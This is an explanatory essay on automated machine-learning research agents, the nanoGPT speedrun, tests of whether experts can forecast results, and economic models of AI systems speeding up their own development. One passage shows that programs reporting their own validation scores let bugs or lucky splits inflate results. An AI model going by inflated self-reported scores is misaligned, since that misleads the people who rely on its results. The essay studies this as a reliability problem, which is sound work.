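Zou and colleagues attribute the near-tie to how common improvements are. If many small edits raise the score, a hill-climber such as Autoresearch finds them quickly without wasting experiments elsewhere. If few edits help, it can get stuck at a local optimum.

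To check this, the researchers measured how much improvement the agents found on each task relative to how far they moved from the original code. On the nine tasks where improvements were densest, Autoresearch averaged 0.349 and ranked first. On the other nine it averaged 0.035 and ranked sixth of seven, counting a new agent the researchers built to test the explanation. AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.067 on those nine, but nearly all of its lead over Autoresearch comes from two tasks, and scores on one of them varied widely between repeats. The density measure is also partly circular, because it comes from the same runs whose results it is meant to explain.

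The new agent, AdaptiveSearch, starts as a hill-climber. If progress nearly stops for 50 experiments, it starts up to three branches from its best programs so far and requires each to begin with a different kind of idea. It averaged 0.208 on the 18 tasks and ranked first or second in both groups. That fits the explanation, but new tasks would be a better test. Zou and colleagues designed AdaptiveSearch after seeing how the other agents did on these tasks, and they used the earlier runs to calibrate how far a search should move from the original code.

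The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no correlation with its results (0.01). *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, had found on eight tasks that agents with more diverse ideas did better.

Experiments on mathematical problems can take seconds, which allows much larger samples. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared 30 search procedures on three such problems with four language models, using more than 3.1 million model responses. Their baseline samples several edits to the best program so far and moves to the best result, much like hill sampling. No procedure was significantly better than this baseline across the 12 combinations of problem and model. The most promising one, which edited a random earlier program 20% of the time, had a p-value of 0.023, but this rose to 0.68 after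 correction for the number of procedures tested. The full version of OpenEvolve ranked last.

Gupta and colleagues had more success with the principle behind successive halving. They simulated starting 12 searches with different procedures, then cutting the number to five a quarter of the way through, two at the halfway point and one at three quarters. This used as much compute as five full searches and scored 85.75% on average, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline. Nearly 90% of the gain came from the Heilbronn triangle problem, where evolution also had its largest lead over independent sampling.

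### What the agent can do to a program

An agent needs a search strategy to choose which program to work on, and a set of actions it can apply to that program. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, call these actions operators. AIDE, for example, has separate prompts for drafting a new program, fixing a bug and making a single improvement. They varied the operators and the search strategy separately on 22 competitions from MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle contests. An agent had 24 hours and one GPU for each contest, and the score was the share of attempts that would have won a medal.

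With AIDE's operators, replacing its greedy strategy with evolution or Monte Carlo tree search did not help. The team then wrote new operators that prompted the model for simple programs at first and more complex ones later, encouraged longer reasoning, and showed the model only the earlier attempts relevant to the current step. With the greedy strategy unchanged, they raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching to tree search raised it to about 47%, so the operators contributed several times as much as the strategy. The new operators also used about twice as many tokens.

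The computing environment mattered even more. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE in their own environment, its medal rate was 45.9%, compared with the 35.2% that MLE-bench's developers had reported for AIDE with the same language model. A difference in medal rate between two published agents can therefore be larger than any effect of search strategy without being caused by search.

Medal rates have since risen considerably. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei, reports a medal rate of 70.2% on all 75 contests within 24 hours, 4.9 points above the best earlier result. Its agent can return to a saved state of its files and continue from there.

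### Overfitting to the validation score

A research agent chooses programs by their validation scores, but the contest ranks them on separate test data. The more programs the agent compares, the more luck is likely to have raised the validation score of the one it chooses.

Suppose an agent tries 100 designs for the photograph network. Their true accuracies have a standard deviation of $s = 0.5$ points, and each measurement has an error of $e = 0.7$ points, about right for 2,000 photographs. The best validation score will be about $2.5\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$, or 2.2 points, above the average design. The true advantage of the chosen design is smaller:

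$$2.5 \times \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

With perfect measurements the agent would have gained 1.25 points, so noise costs it over 40% of the possible gain.

Toledo and colleagues found such a gap in all their agents. AIDE's validation results kept improving over the 24 hours, while its test results levelled off and then slipped slightly. If the agents had picked their final program by test score, medal rates would have been 9 to 13 points higher. That exceeds the gain from the new operators, but no real agent could achieve all of it, partly because choosing by test score favours programs that were lucky on the test data.

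In the photograph example, trying more designs still improves the winner's true accuracy, but more slowly than it appears to. A search whose results get worse over time must have another problem, possibly a rare bug that produces a perfect validation score. If 1% of programs have such a bug, a search of 100 programs has a 63% chance of producing at least one of them, and a selection loop will then build on that program.

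*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) traced the decline to unreliable evaluation. In earlier agents, each program split the data and reported its own score, so a lucky split or a bug could give a poor program the top score. The AIRA2 system fixes the split in advance, hides the labels and calculates every score itself. It also reserves a further 10% of the labelled data for choosing the final program. On 30 MLE-bench contests, these changes stopped the decline and raised the agent's percentile rank among human entrants by about 15 points after 24 hours and nearly 20 after 72.

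The agents apparently had not overfit in the usual sense. Choosing the final program by the scores that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it by scores on data the search had not used, and test results kept improving either way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting could still appear in longer searches.

### Eight GPUs with and without feedback

The same paper contains one of the clearest measurements of what feedback adds in machine learning research. Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed one part of their system at a time. In the version without evolution, eight agents each wrote and debugged a program, submitted it and started again with no memory of earlier attempts. The attempts were therefore independent samples, though each was a long piece of work. The table shows the average percentile rank after three lengths of search. All runs used Gemini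 3.0 Pro except where noted.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| No evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One model response per edit, without testing or debugging | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Programs report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

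Evolution's lead over independent sampling grew from 5 points to 8 and then 11. Each average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the early leads are uncertain. However, part of that error comes from differences between contests that affect both versions equally.

Independent sampling needed roughly ten times as much budget as evolution to reach the same score. It reached 65.2 after 72 hours, and interpolation suggests that evolution passed that score after six to eight. The one-GPU results are similar, since evolution on one GPU scored 63.5 after 72 hours, nearly the same as independent sampling on eight. The multiplier would be much larger for higher scores, because independent sampling gained only 1.2 points in its last 48 hours. In Gideoni and colleagues' Kaggle comparison, agents that saw earlier programs also did better than those that started afresh.

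AIRA2 mostly avoids waiting for results by giving each free GPU its next task immediately, based on the results already available. It scored 59.9 with eight GPUs in three hours, slightly better than with one GPU in 24 hours, and the advantage per GPU-hour grew in longer searches.

Letting the agent test and debug within each edit added 5.5 points after three hours but only 2.3 after 72 hours. With enough time, the evolutionary loop corrected most of the same mistakes.

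### Local search with an informed proposer

None of these experiments includes a blind search. Autoresearch comes closest because it is a local search, but GPT-5.4 writes its changes and draws on extensive knowledge of training neural networks. Some of the ideas that Claude models proposed in Si and colleagues' study closely resembled papers from the previous three months, even though the models couldn't search the literature. All six agents in FML-bench also had prior knowledge, so the small differences between them don't measure how much it helps.

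In the last row of the AIRA2 table, replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the rank after 24 hours by 9.7 points, somewhat more than evolution had added. If one model update adds that much, replacing the model with random edits would presumably lower the rank by far more. But the newer model may also be better at debugging and interpreting results, so the gain may not come entirely from better ideas.

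A blind baseline could choose random values for a script's existing settings, which would be a fair comparison for Sonnet's tuning on the post-training task. It could also combine known components or edit the code at random, the same two options a blind version of ASI-Arch would have.

Most random edits would crash, but a crash takes much less GPU time than a full training run. If only one edit in 100 ran and each failure took 15 seconds, the 99 failures would take about 25 minutes, the same as one full training run in Si and colleagues' pre-training task. On the same GPU budget, the blind search would still complete about half as many full experiments as a proposer whose code always ran.

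## Human researchers as directed searchers

People designed nearly all the starting points and baselines in the searches described so far, but nobody has given a research group and a program that makes random edits the same budget and compared the results. Evidence on the value of human direction is therefore indirect, and comes from public records of progress, attempts to reproduce published gains, and tests of whether experts can predict which idea will work.

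### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

The nanoGPT speedrun has an unusually complete log of people improving one training script. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) challenge contestants to train a language model on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on a fixed set of web text is 3.28 or lower. Contestants may change the architecture, the optimizer or the batch size, but not the streams of training and validation text. They must submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. The starting point, in May 2024, was Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes.

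By October 2026, nearly 100 records had brought the time down to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the latest record and lists the others since January 2025. Over the whole history, seven records each cut the time by more than a fifth.

| Date | Time before and after | Main ideas |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 45 to 31.4 minutes | Tuned learning rate, a newer way of encoding word positions |
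| October 2024 | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimizer |
| October 2024 | 22.3 to 15.2 minutes | Newer activation function, normalised attention inputs, some weights starting at zero |
| November 2024 | 10.8 to 8.2 minutes | Extra connections that skip layers, a soft limit on output scores |
| November 2024 | 7.2 to 5.0 minutes | FlexAttention, a software tool for fast attention over long texts |
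| 2026 | 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | Cheaper output calculation early in training, 8-bit arithmetic, a large table of short token sequences |
| October 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | Hints about the next token from a lookup table |

Most steps were much smaller. Of the 76 records since January 2025, the median record cut the time by 1.1%, and 69 cut it by less than 4%. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving counts the same, the last two records account for two thirds of the speed-up in that period.

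The last record started from the fact that the machine's CPUs were mostly idle. Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Some passages, including lines from *Moby-Dick*, appear only one to five times in the table's source text. On these passages, a model trained without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while with hints the loss is 0.03 to 0.19.

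Two earlier records had moved in this direction. One gave the model a learned entry for each pair of neighbouring tokens and saved 5.3%, and the record just before Brunborg's used a table with 84.6 million rows. Each step helped by itself, much as partial discoveries did in the evolution of learning algorithms. But the sixfold gain isn't a sixfold improvement in training, because a model that can look things up in 37 billion tokens has a different task from the early 2025 record holder, which had to learn everything from 0.73 billion.

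### What the log can't show

The log contains only successes. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 people contributed to 77 records, but nobody knows how many other ideas they tried, so we can't calculate a hit rate or a budget multiplier. The amount of effort also varied. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by autumn. Either better ideas or more people working on it could explain the drop.

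Many of the ideas came from outside the speedrun. A researcher who classified the first 77 records with a language model's help attributed a 6.7-fold speed-up to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0-fold to adapted techniques and 1.6-fold to ideas invented for the speedrun. Knowing which published technique to try is a form of direction, but other people had already run the experiments that produced it. Some records involved hardly any research. One came from installing a new version of PyTorch, the software the script runs on, which cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes.

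Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. They cut the time by 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%, which is typical for the period. One of the agents, Station, also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Wang (2026) reported in June that a system from the company Recursive had lowered the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, though Brunborg's list has no record at 77.34. These systems started from a script that people had already made very fast, whereas the automated search by Si and colleagues started from a slow one and stopped at 19.7 minutes, a time people had beaten by mid-October 2024.

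### Gains that shrink when others test them

A change that speeds up a small model may do less for a larger one. Jordan and colleagues scaled their October 2024 script up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched the GPT-2 model of that size on a standard benchmark for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. The same script had trained the small model about 3.5 times faster than the original.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of shrinkage in the speedups claimed for new optimizers, which were typically said to train language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and tuned each optimizer separately. For each setting in turn, they tried every value on a grid while holding the other settings fixed, and kept a change if it lowered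 the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped.

No alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times faster than tuned AdamW, and the best were only about 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, lower loss no longer meant better results on other tasks. After the longest training runs, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on a set of benchmarks, and the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%.

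Much of the original advantage had come from weak baselines. Many of the papers had used a recipe from GPT-3, and changing only its learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Sweeping one setting, which requires no insight into optimization, therefore gave as large a speed-up as most of the papers had claimed for their new optimizers. Lion, which an evolutionary search had found, ran at about AdamW's speed, at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly faster. Muon and other optimizers that people had designed around whole weight matrices were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 520 million parameters.

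The advantage may not keep shrinking. Wen, Hall and colleagues extrapolate that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a modest amount of data, but they also note that Kimi K2, a much larger model, was trained with a variant of Muon.

Changes to the transformer architecture have a similar history. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 published modifications in one codebase and found that many brought no improvement. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer ones in models with 1.2 billion parameters, all trained with the same data and settings. Six scored better than the baseline by more than two standard deviations of its random variation, six scored worse by that much, and the other seven fell within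 that range.

After a correction for the number of comparisons, two improvements remained significant, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters. Even this count may be too high, because the estimate of random variation rests on three baseline runs. Under a test that allows for such a small sample, the best modification, Softpick, has a p-value of 0.0053, which rises to about 0.10 after the same correction. Softpick gained 0.9 percentage points, while the worst modification lost 16.

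These tests can also underrate new ideas. Zhao and colleagues kept the baseline's settings for every modification, while Wen, Hall and colleagues had found that even similar optimizers need quite different ones. Replicating a method without tuning it may understate its gain, even if the original paper overstated that gain by tuning its own method more carefully than the baseline. The true number of successes among the 19 ideas is probably somewhat higher than one or two.

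This success rate also covers only ideas that had already worked for someone. Every modification had a published result in its favour, so the rate excludes the failures that researchers discarded before running experiments or after a week of them. The rate for all the ideas researchers try must be lower.

### Can experts pick the better idea?

If researchers could foresee results, they could skip most of the failures. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether results can be predicted, using pairs of competing methods. Each pair came from a conference paper that had compared both methods on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them. The forecaster read descriptions with the results removed and had to pick the winner.

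Wen, Si and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, assigned five to each of five topics they knew, and gave them 45 pairs in all. A majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%. The best forecaster on each topic scored 60.0% overall, but that figure is inflated because Wen, Si and colleagues chose those people by their scores on the same questions. The experts also didn't agree with each other much. An individual's answer matched the group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

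A version of GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers, got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), seven more than the experts. With so few pairs, that lead could easily be luck. The system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, so the experts had received an unusually hard selection. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, which could not have been in its training data, the system was right 21 times, which is also compatible with guessing.

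A successor paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick the winner of each. The model scored 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. Both papers present each pair to a model in both orders and count an answer only if it is right both times. A model that guessed independently each time would therefore score 25%, and one that guessed once and kept its choice would score 50%.

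The small model's advantage did not extend beyond its own field. On pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Its training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years, so it may have learned which kinds of method tend to win there. Mule and colleagues also found that most of their trained models leaned towards newer ideas on the easiest pairs. But a variant trained to reason before answering scored 67.5% on the pairs that Wen, Si and colleagues collected.

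Research taste includes judging which ideas will matter to other researchers, as well as which will score higher. TastyBench, a small benchmark for language models, uses citations as a stand-in for how much an idea matters to other researchers. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations over their first 15 months. A model reads short summaries of the papers in pairs and picks the more promising one from each pair. Its choices produce a second ranking to compare with the citation ranking.

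Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525 only when it could read the papers' full introductions and methods, which often discuss the results. The test has no human baseline, so experts might do no better. Citations also depend on the authors' fame and on timing. With 38 papers, a correlation below about 0.32 is indistinguishable from zero.

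### What a forecast saves

Even a weak forecast can be useful when running an idea takes much longer than judging it. Suppose one idea in 50 is worth finding, and a team can think of more ideas than it can run. If it runs them in random order, it needs 50 runs on average to find a good one. Now suppose the team pairs its ideas and runs only the one in each pair that a forecaster prefers. If the forecaster picks the better idea with probability $p$, the team keeps a good idea with probability $p$ but runs only half as many ideas. Good ideas are then $2p$ times as common among those the team runs, and the average number of runs needed to find one falls to $50/(2p)$.

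With the system's accuracy of $p = 0.644$, the team needs about 39 runs, or 22% fewer. The team can also choose the idea for each run through a knockout tournament among eight ideas, which takes three rounds and multiplies the density of good ideas by $(2p)^3$.

| Accuracy of each choice | Runs needed, choosing from 2 ideas | Runs needed, choosing from 8 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 48.9% (majority of experts) | 51 | 53 |
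| 60.0% (best expert on each topic) | 42 | 29 |
| 64.4% (trained GPT-4.1, same pairs) | 39 | 23 |
| 77.0% (trained GPT-4.1, all pairs) | 32 | 14 |
| 100% | 25 | 6 |

The calculation assumes that extra ideas take no resources to produce, that all runs take equal resources, and that the forecaster is as accurate on the team's ideas as on published ones. It also assumes the same accuracy for every pair. This probably understates accuracy for a standout idea, since the model that Mule and colleagues trained was right on 71% of the closest pairs and about 85% of the others. It probably overstates accuracy in the later rounds of a tournament, where a good idea is compared with ideas that the forecaster has already preferred once.

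In the unpublished projects, carrying out an idea took an average of 103 hours of expert work, so avoiding 11 runs would save over 1,100 hours. A panel of five experts spends about 45 minutes on a pair, and would save as much time as it spends if its accuracy were just 50.4%. The panels in the experiment were less accurate than that, but the low threshold explains why even a little foresight would be useful.

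### Trial and error, or the choice of where to look?

The results so far partly support the view that machine learning research is mostly trial and error. Experts did no better than chance at choosing between two methods, most published modifications failed to help in a new setting, and a learning-rate sweep matched the claimed gains of new optimizers. On this view, the field resembles evolution in a large population, because thousands of people try things and copy the changes that work.

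But the forecasting tests compare informed ideas only with each other. Someone had thought both methods in each pair promising enough to build and test, so the tests don't measure an expert's ability to reject hopeless ideas quickly. In the search for Lion, even the best random program did worse than AdamW, whereas 13 of the 19 modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested did about as well as a strong baseline or better. This comparison favors the modifications, because they change one part of a working design and had passed earlier tests. It would be fairer to compare them with random swaps of known components. Still, an expert's knowledge could greatly increase the share of good designs among those considered without helping much in the choice between two promising ones.

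The development of Muon combined the two kinds of search. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it has roughly equal strength in all directions. Jordan and colleagues took a fast method for doing this from a draft of a theoretical paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, and say the standard exact calculation would have been too slow to be useful. They then found by experiment, largely on a small image-recognition task, where momentum should enter the calculation and which coefficients worked best. Theory had already narrowed the search to these few choices. Brunborg's decision to use the idle processors likewise opened up designs that tuning on the GPUs could not have reached.

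Such stories are told in hindsight. If dozens of people each try a different hunch, a few will look skilled at choosing even if nobody is. Repeated success by the same person would be better evidence, but we can't get it from the speedrun log. Jordan shares the credit for four of the five largest steps in 2024, but he also shares it for every record from the second to the tenth, so his share of the large steps may reflect how much of the early work he did.

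An experiment with agents comes closer to separating the two skills. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), one agent running GPT-5.5 and another running Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a track of the speedrun where contestants can change only the optimizer, its settings and the initial weights. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Over about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the agents lowered the record from the human best of 2,990 steps to 2,930 by tuning and combining methods that people had submitted. In one phase, the instructions required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

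The agents also sometimes tried a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, a mistake Wen, Hall and colleagues describe, and so dropped methods that might have worked. The failure in the novelty phase may therefore be due partly to poor testing rather than poor ideas. Both people and newer models have since done better on the same track. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models, the best model, Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps. That closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, which implies a human record of about 2,600 steps.

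## What the gains imply for AI systems that improve AI designs

The speedrun agents, which run on language models, were improving how language models are trained. If AI becomes good enough at such work, it might speed up its own development. The argument that it will has four premises: better AI chooses better experiments, better choices yield more progress from each unit of compute, that progress produces better AI, and the cycle repeats quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If only the last premise is false, AI still speeds up research, but the effect fades.

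### Natural selection and deliberate design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an early version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Natural selection searches blindly, because mutations are random and selection favours only those that help immediately. It still turned an ape's brain into a human one in a few million years, and Yudkowsky saw no sign that the later steps had needed much more selection than the earlier ones. Human designers can look ahead and change several parts at once, and in a few centuries they have built machines that natural selection never produced. An AI able to redesign itself would apply that foresight to its own intelligence. How much it improved would depend on what Yudkowsky called the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by working on its own design.

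Comparing evolution with engineering doesn't isolate the effect of foresight, because engineers have other advantages too. They start from what earlier engineers learned, test a design in days, and don't need every intermediate version to survive and reproduce.

The economist Robin Hanson, who had been debating Yudkowsky since 2008, replied that progress comes mostly from many small innovations by people across the economy. A single system improving itself would have to out-innovate all of them, and Hanson doubted that a few deep insights could give it such a lead. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between the two in 2011 and planned a new panel on the question for October 2026, according to a sponsor's note in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026). Most recent records in the nanoGPT speedrun cut the time by about 1%, as Hanson would expect, but the latest cut it by a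 factor of six, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

### The number of experiments times the value of each

In a simple model, monthly progress is the number of experiments, $N$, times the average value of each, $v$. Faster coding and cheaper training raise $N$, and better research taste raises $v$. With a budget multiplier of four, 100 experiments achieve as much as 400 did before.

Suppose an AI company runs 100 experiments a month and needs 1,200 to double the quality of its software, so the first doubling takes 12 months. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling needs 50% more work than the one before. The company's AI then starts choosing the experiments and gets four times as much progress from each. The table shows how many months each doubling takes, depending on whether this multiplier grows as the software improves.

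| Budget multiplier | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 |
| Fixed at 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 15.2 |
| Starts at 4, grows 20% per doubling | 3 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Starts at 4, grows 50% per doubling | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Starts at 4, grows 100% per doubling | 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

A fixed multiplier is a one-time gain. Every doubling takes a quarter of the time it would have taken without AI, but each still takes longer than the last, and the fifth takes longer than the first would have taken without AI. In this example, the work gets 50% harder with each doubling, so progress accelerates only if the multiplier grows by more than 50% per doubling. In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 12 months, so in practice something the model leaves out would have to slow progress first.

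Most of the experiments on tuning, architecture search and code evolution measured the multiplier over blind search at only one level of capability, so they can't be used to tell whether it grows as capability increases. Experiments that put a stronger language model into the same search are more relevant, but their results are mixed. Moving from Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro helped a research agent more than evolution did, while a Qwen model more than 30 times larger than another tuned the autoresearch script no better. The table should also use the AI's advantage over the people who already direct the company's research, which could be far smaller than its advantage over blind search.

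*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, uses a similar model. It assumes that AI has replaced all human researchers and that the amount of hardware is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling of efficiency requires less than twice as much work as the last. In one example, each doubling requires three times as much work as the last, so successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In another, each requires 1.5 times as much, so they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months.

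Forethought expresses this with a parameter $r$, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the previous one, which is 35% longer if $r$ is 0.7 and 18% shorter if it is 1.4. Software can improve quickly even when each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month and $r$ were 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold within a year.

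The research group Epoch AI estimated $r$ by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Forethought reports a central estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates elsewhere are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these are above the threshold of 1, but the range for computer vision includes values below it. Counting researchers also misses ideas borrowed from other fields. A more serious problem is that these researchers had a growing supply of compute for their experiments, which the AI researchers in Forethought's model wouldn't have.

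### Can thinking replace compute?

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here $L$ is research labour, $K$ is compute for experiments and $Y$ is the pace of progress, each relative to today. Because the weights are equal, a small increase in either input would currently help by the same amount. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If $\sigma$ is below 1, adding labour without compute cannot raise the pace above $2^{-1/\rho}$. The table shows the pace of progress with today's compute and more labour.

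| Research labour | $\sigma = 0.71$ | $\sigma = 0.83$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times today's | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

One estimate puts $\sigma$ at about 0.7 in US manufacturing. If AI research had the same value, even unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers would make progress less than six times as fast as now. Economic estimates of $\rho$ range from −1.2 to −0.15, so the maximum speedup could be anywhere from about 2 to 100 times.

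A ceiling of six would mean that, on the same chips, even perfect research taste could never produce experiments worth more than six times the ones researchers run today. That seems low, since researchers can often save compute by thinking, in ways that factory workers can't save machines. Hyperband, for instance, tuned an image-recognition network over 20 times faster than random search by stopping weak runs early. The manufacturing data also cover fairly small changes in the mix of labour and capital, whereas AI could multiply research labour a thousandfold.

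The history of the field also gives reason to doubt a low $\sigma$. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude and research labour by only three or four. If neither could replace the other, the shortage of researchers should by now have made extra compute nearly worthless, yet AI companies keep buying it. Defenders of a low $\sigma$ reply that the relevant measure is the number of experiments researchers can run at close to the size of the largest models, which has not grown as fast as raw compute because the models have grown too.

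Which measure one chooses completely changes the estimate. If companies maximise what they get for their money, their spending reveals $\sigma$:

$$\ln(K/L) = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln(w/c)$$

where $w$ is the wage and $c$ is the price of compute. Rough data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 give a $\sigma$ of 2.58 for raw compute, with a standard error of 0.68. As compute became cheaper, the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that the two are easy to substitute. Counting near-frontier experiments instead gives −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30. These experiments became more expensive, but the companies kept running about as many per employee. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is compatible with zero, in which case extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

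The second estimate is especially fragile. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so the calculation uses OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute for every company and year. This comes close to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so both inputs grow and the feedback can continue even when $\sigma$ is below 1. This works only if the company keeps its experiments the same size. If it uses the savings to train larger models, near-frontier experiments grow as well and their number stays the same.

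Fixed compute also lowers the effective $r$. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled each year. If compute accounts for two thirds of the research input and $\sigma$ is 1, these figures give an $r$ of about 0.96. When AI multiplies labour and compute stays fixed, only labour's third of the input grows, so the effective $r$ falls to about 0.3. The same correction would reduce the computer-vision estimate from 1.4 to less than 0.5.

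These corrected figures are evidence against runaway progress on fixed hardware, though not strong evidence. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies, and if their research has grown more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise $r$. A better test would assign compute budgets to researchers at random and measure how much progress each researcher makes.

### Research taste as a number

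Some forecasts include research taste explicitly. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumes that AI research would go five times as fast with an AI that matched the best human coders, and 25 times as fast with one that matched the best human researchers. The second figure is higher partly because such an AI would also choose experiments well.

The same group's AI Futures Model, in its December 2025 update, assumes that the top researchers' taste is worth 3.7 times the median researcher's. The top researchers are about three standard deviations above the median, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of taste by roughly the same factor. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would then have taste worth $3.7^3$, or about 50, times the median researcher's. The model also caps taste, so growth slows near the cap.

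A survey with 12 responses supports the constant factor. The gain per standard deviation was about the same between the median and the top as between the 90th percentile and the top. The sample is very small and covers only the human range. The model averages taste across everyone in a company, which probably understates the influence of a few people who set the direction for the rest.

Choosing between ideas may not be enough to produce a 50-fold gain. If one idea in 50 is worth finding, a researcher with perfect foresight and enough ideas to choose from would succeed every time, 50 times as often as one who tried ideas in random order. In the earlier forecasting example, a team that picked the best of eight ideas for each run gained about 3.7-fold with 77% accuracy per comparison, and could have gained at most eightfold. Any further gain has to come from thinking of better ideas.

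### Taste comes from experiments

Research taste depends on experience as well as general intelligence, because researchers learn which experiments are informative largely by running experiments. What they learn goes out of date as the field advances, and it is specific to that field. For example, the forecasting model trained on leaderboard results lost its advantage in other fields. The value of each experiment therefore depends partly on how many the researcher has already learned from. A shortage of compute could then slow progress by limiting both the number of experiments now and the experience that would improve later ones.

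AI systems have an advantage over human researchers because one copy can pass what it learns to all the others. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to make its next advance, a human expert might follow ten of them closely, while an AI could learn from all of them. Within a year, the AI might gain more relevant experience than a person does in a career.

An AI system that improves AI designs would have to learn from experience, and current models are not very good at this. The agents that tuned the autoresearch script made poor use of a few hundred earlier results. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models' lack of basic learning abilities limits their productivity, although he expects superintelligence by 2030.

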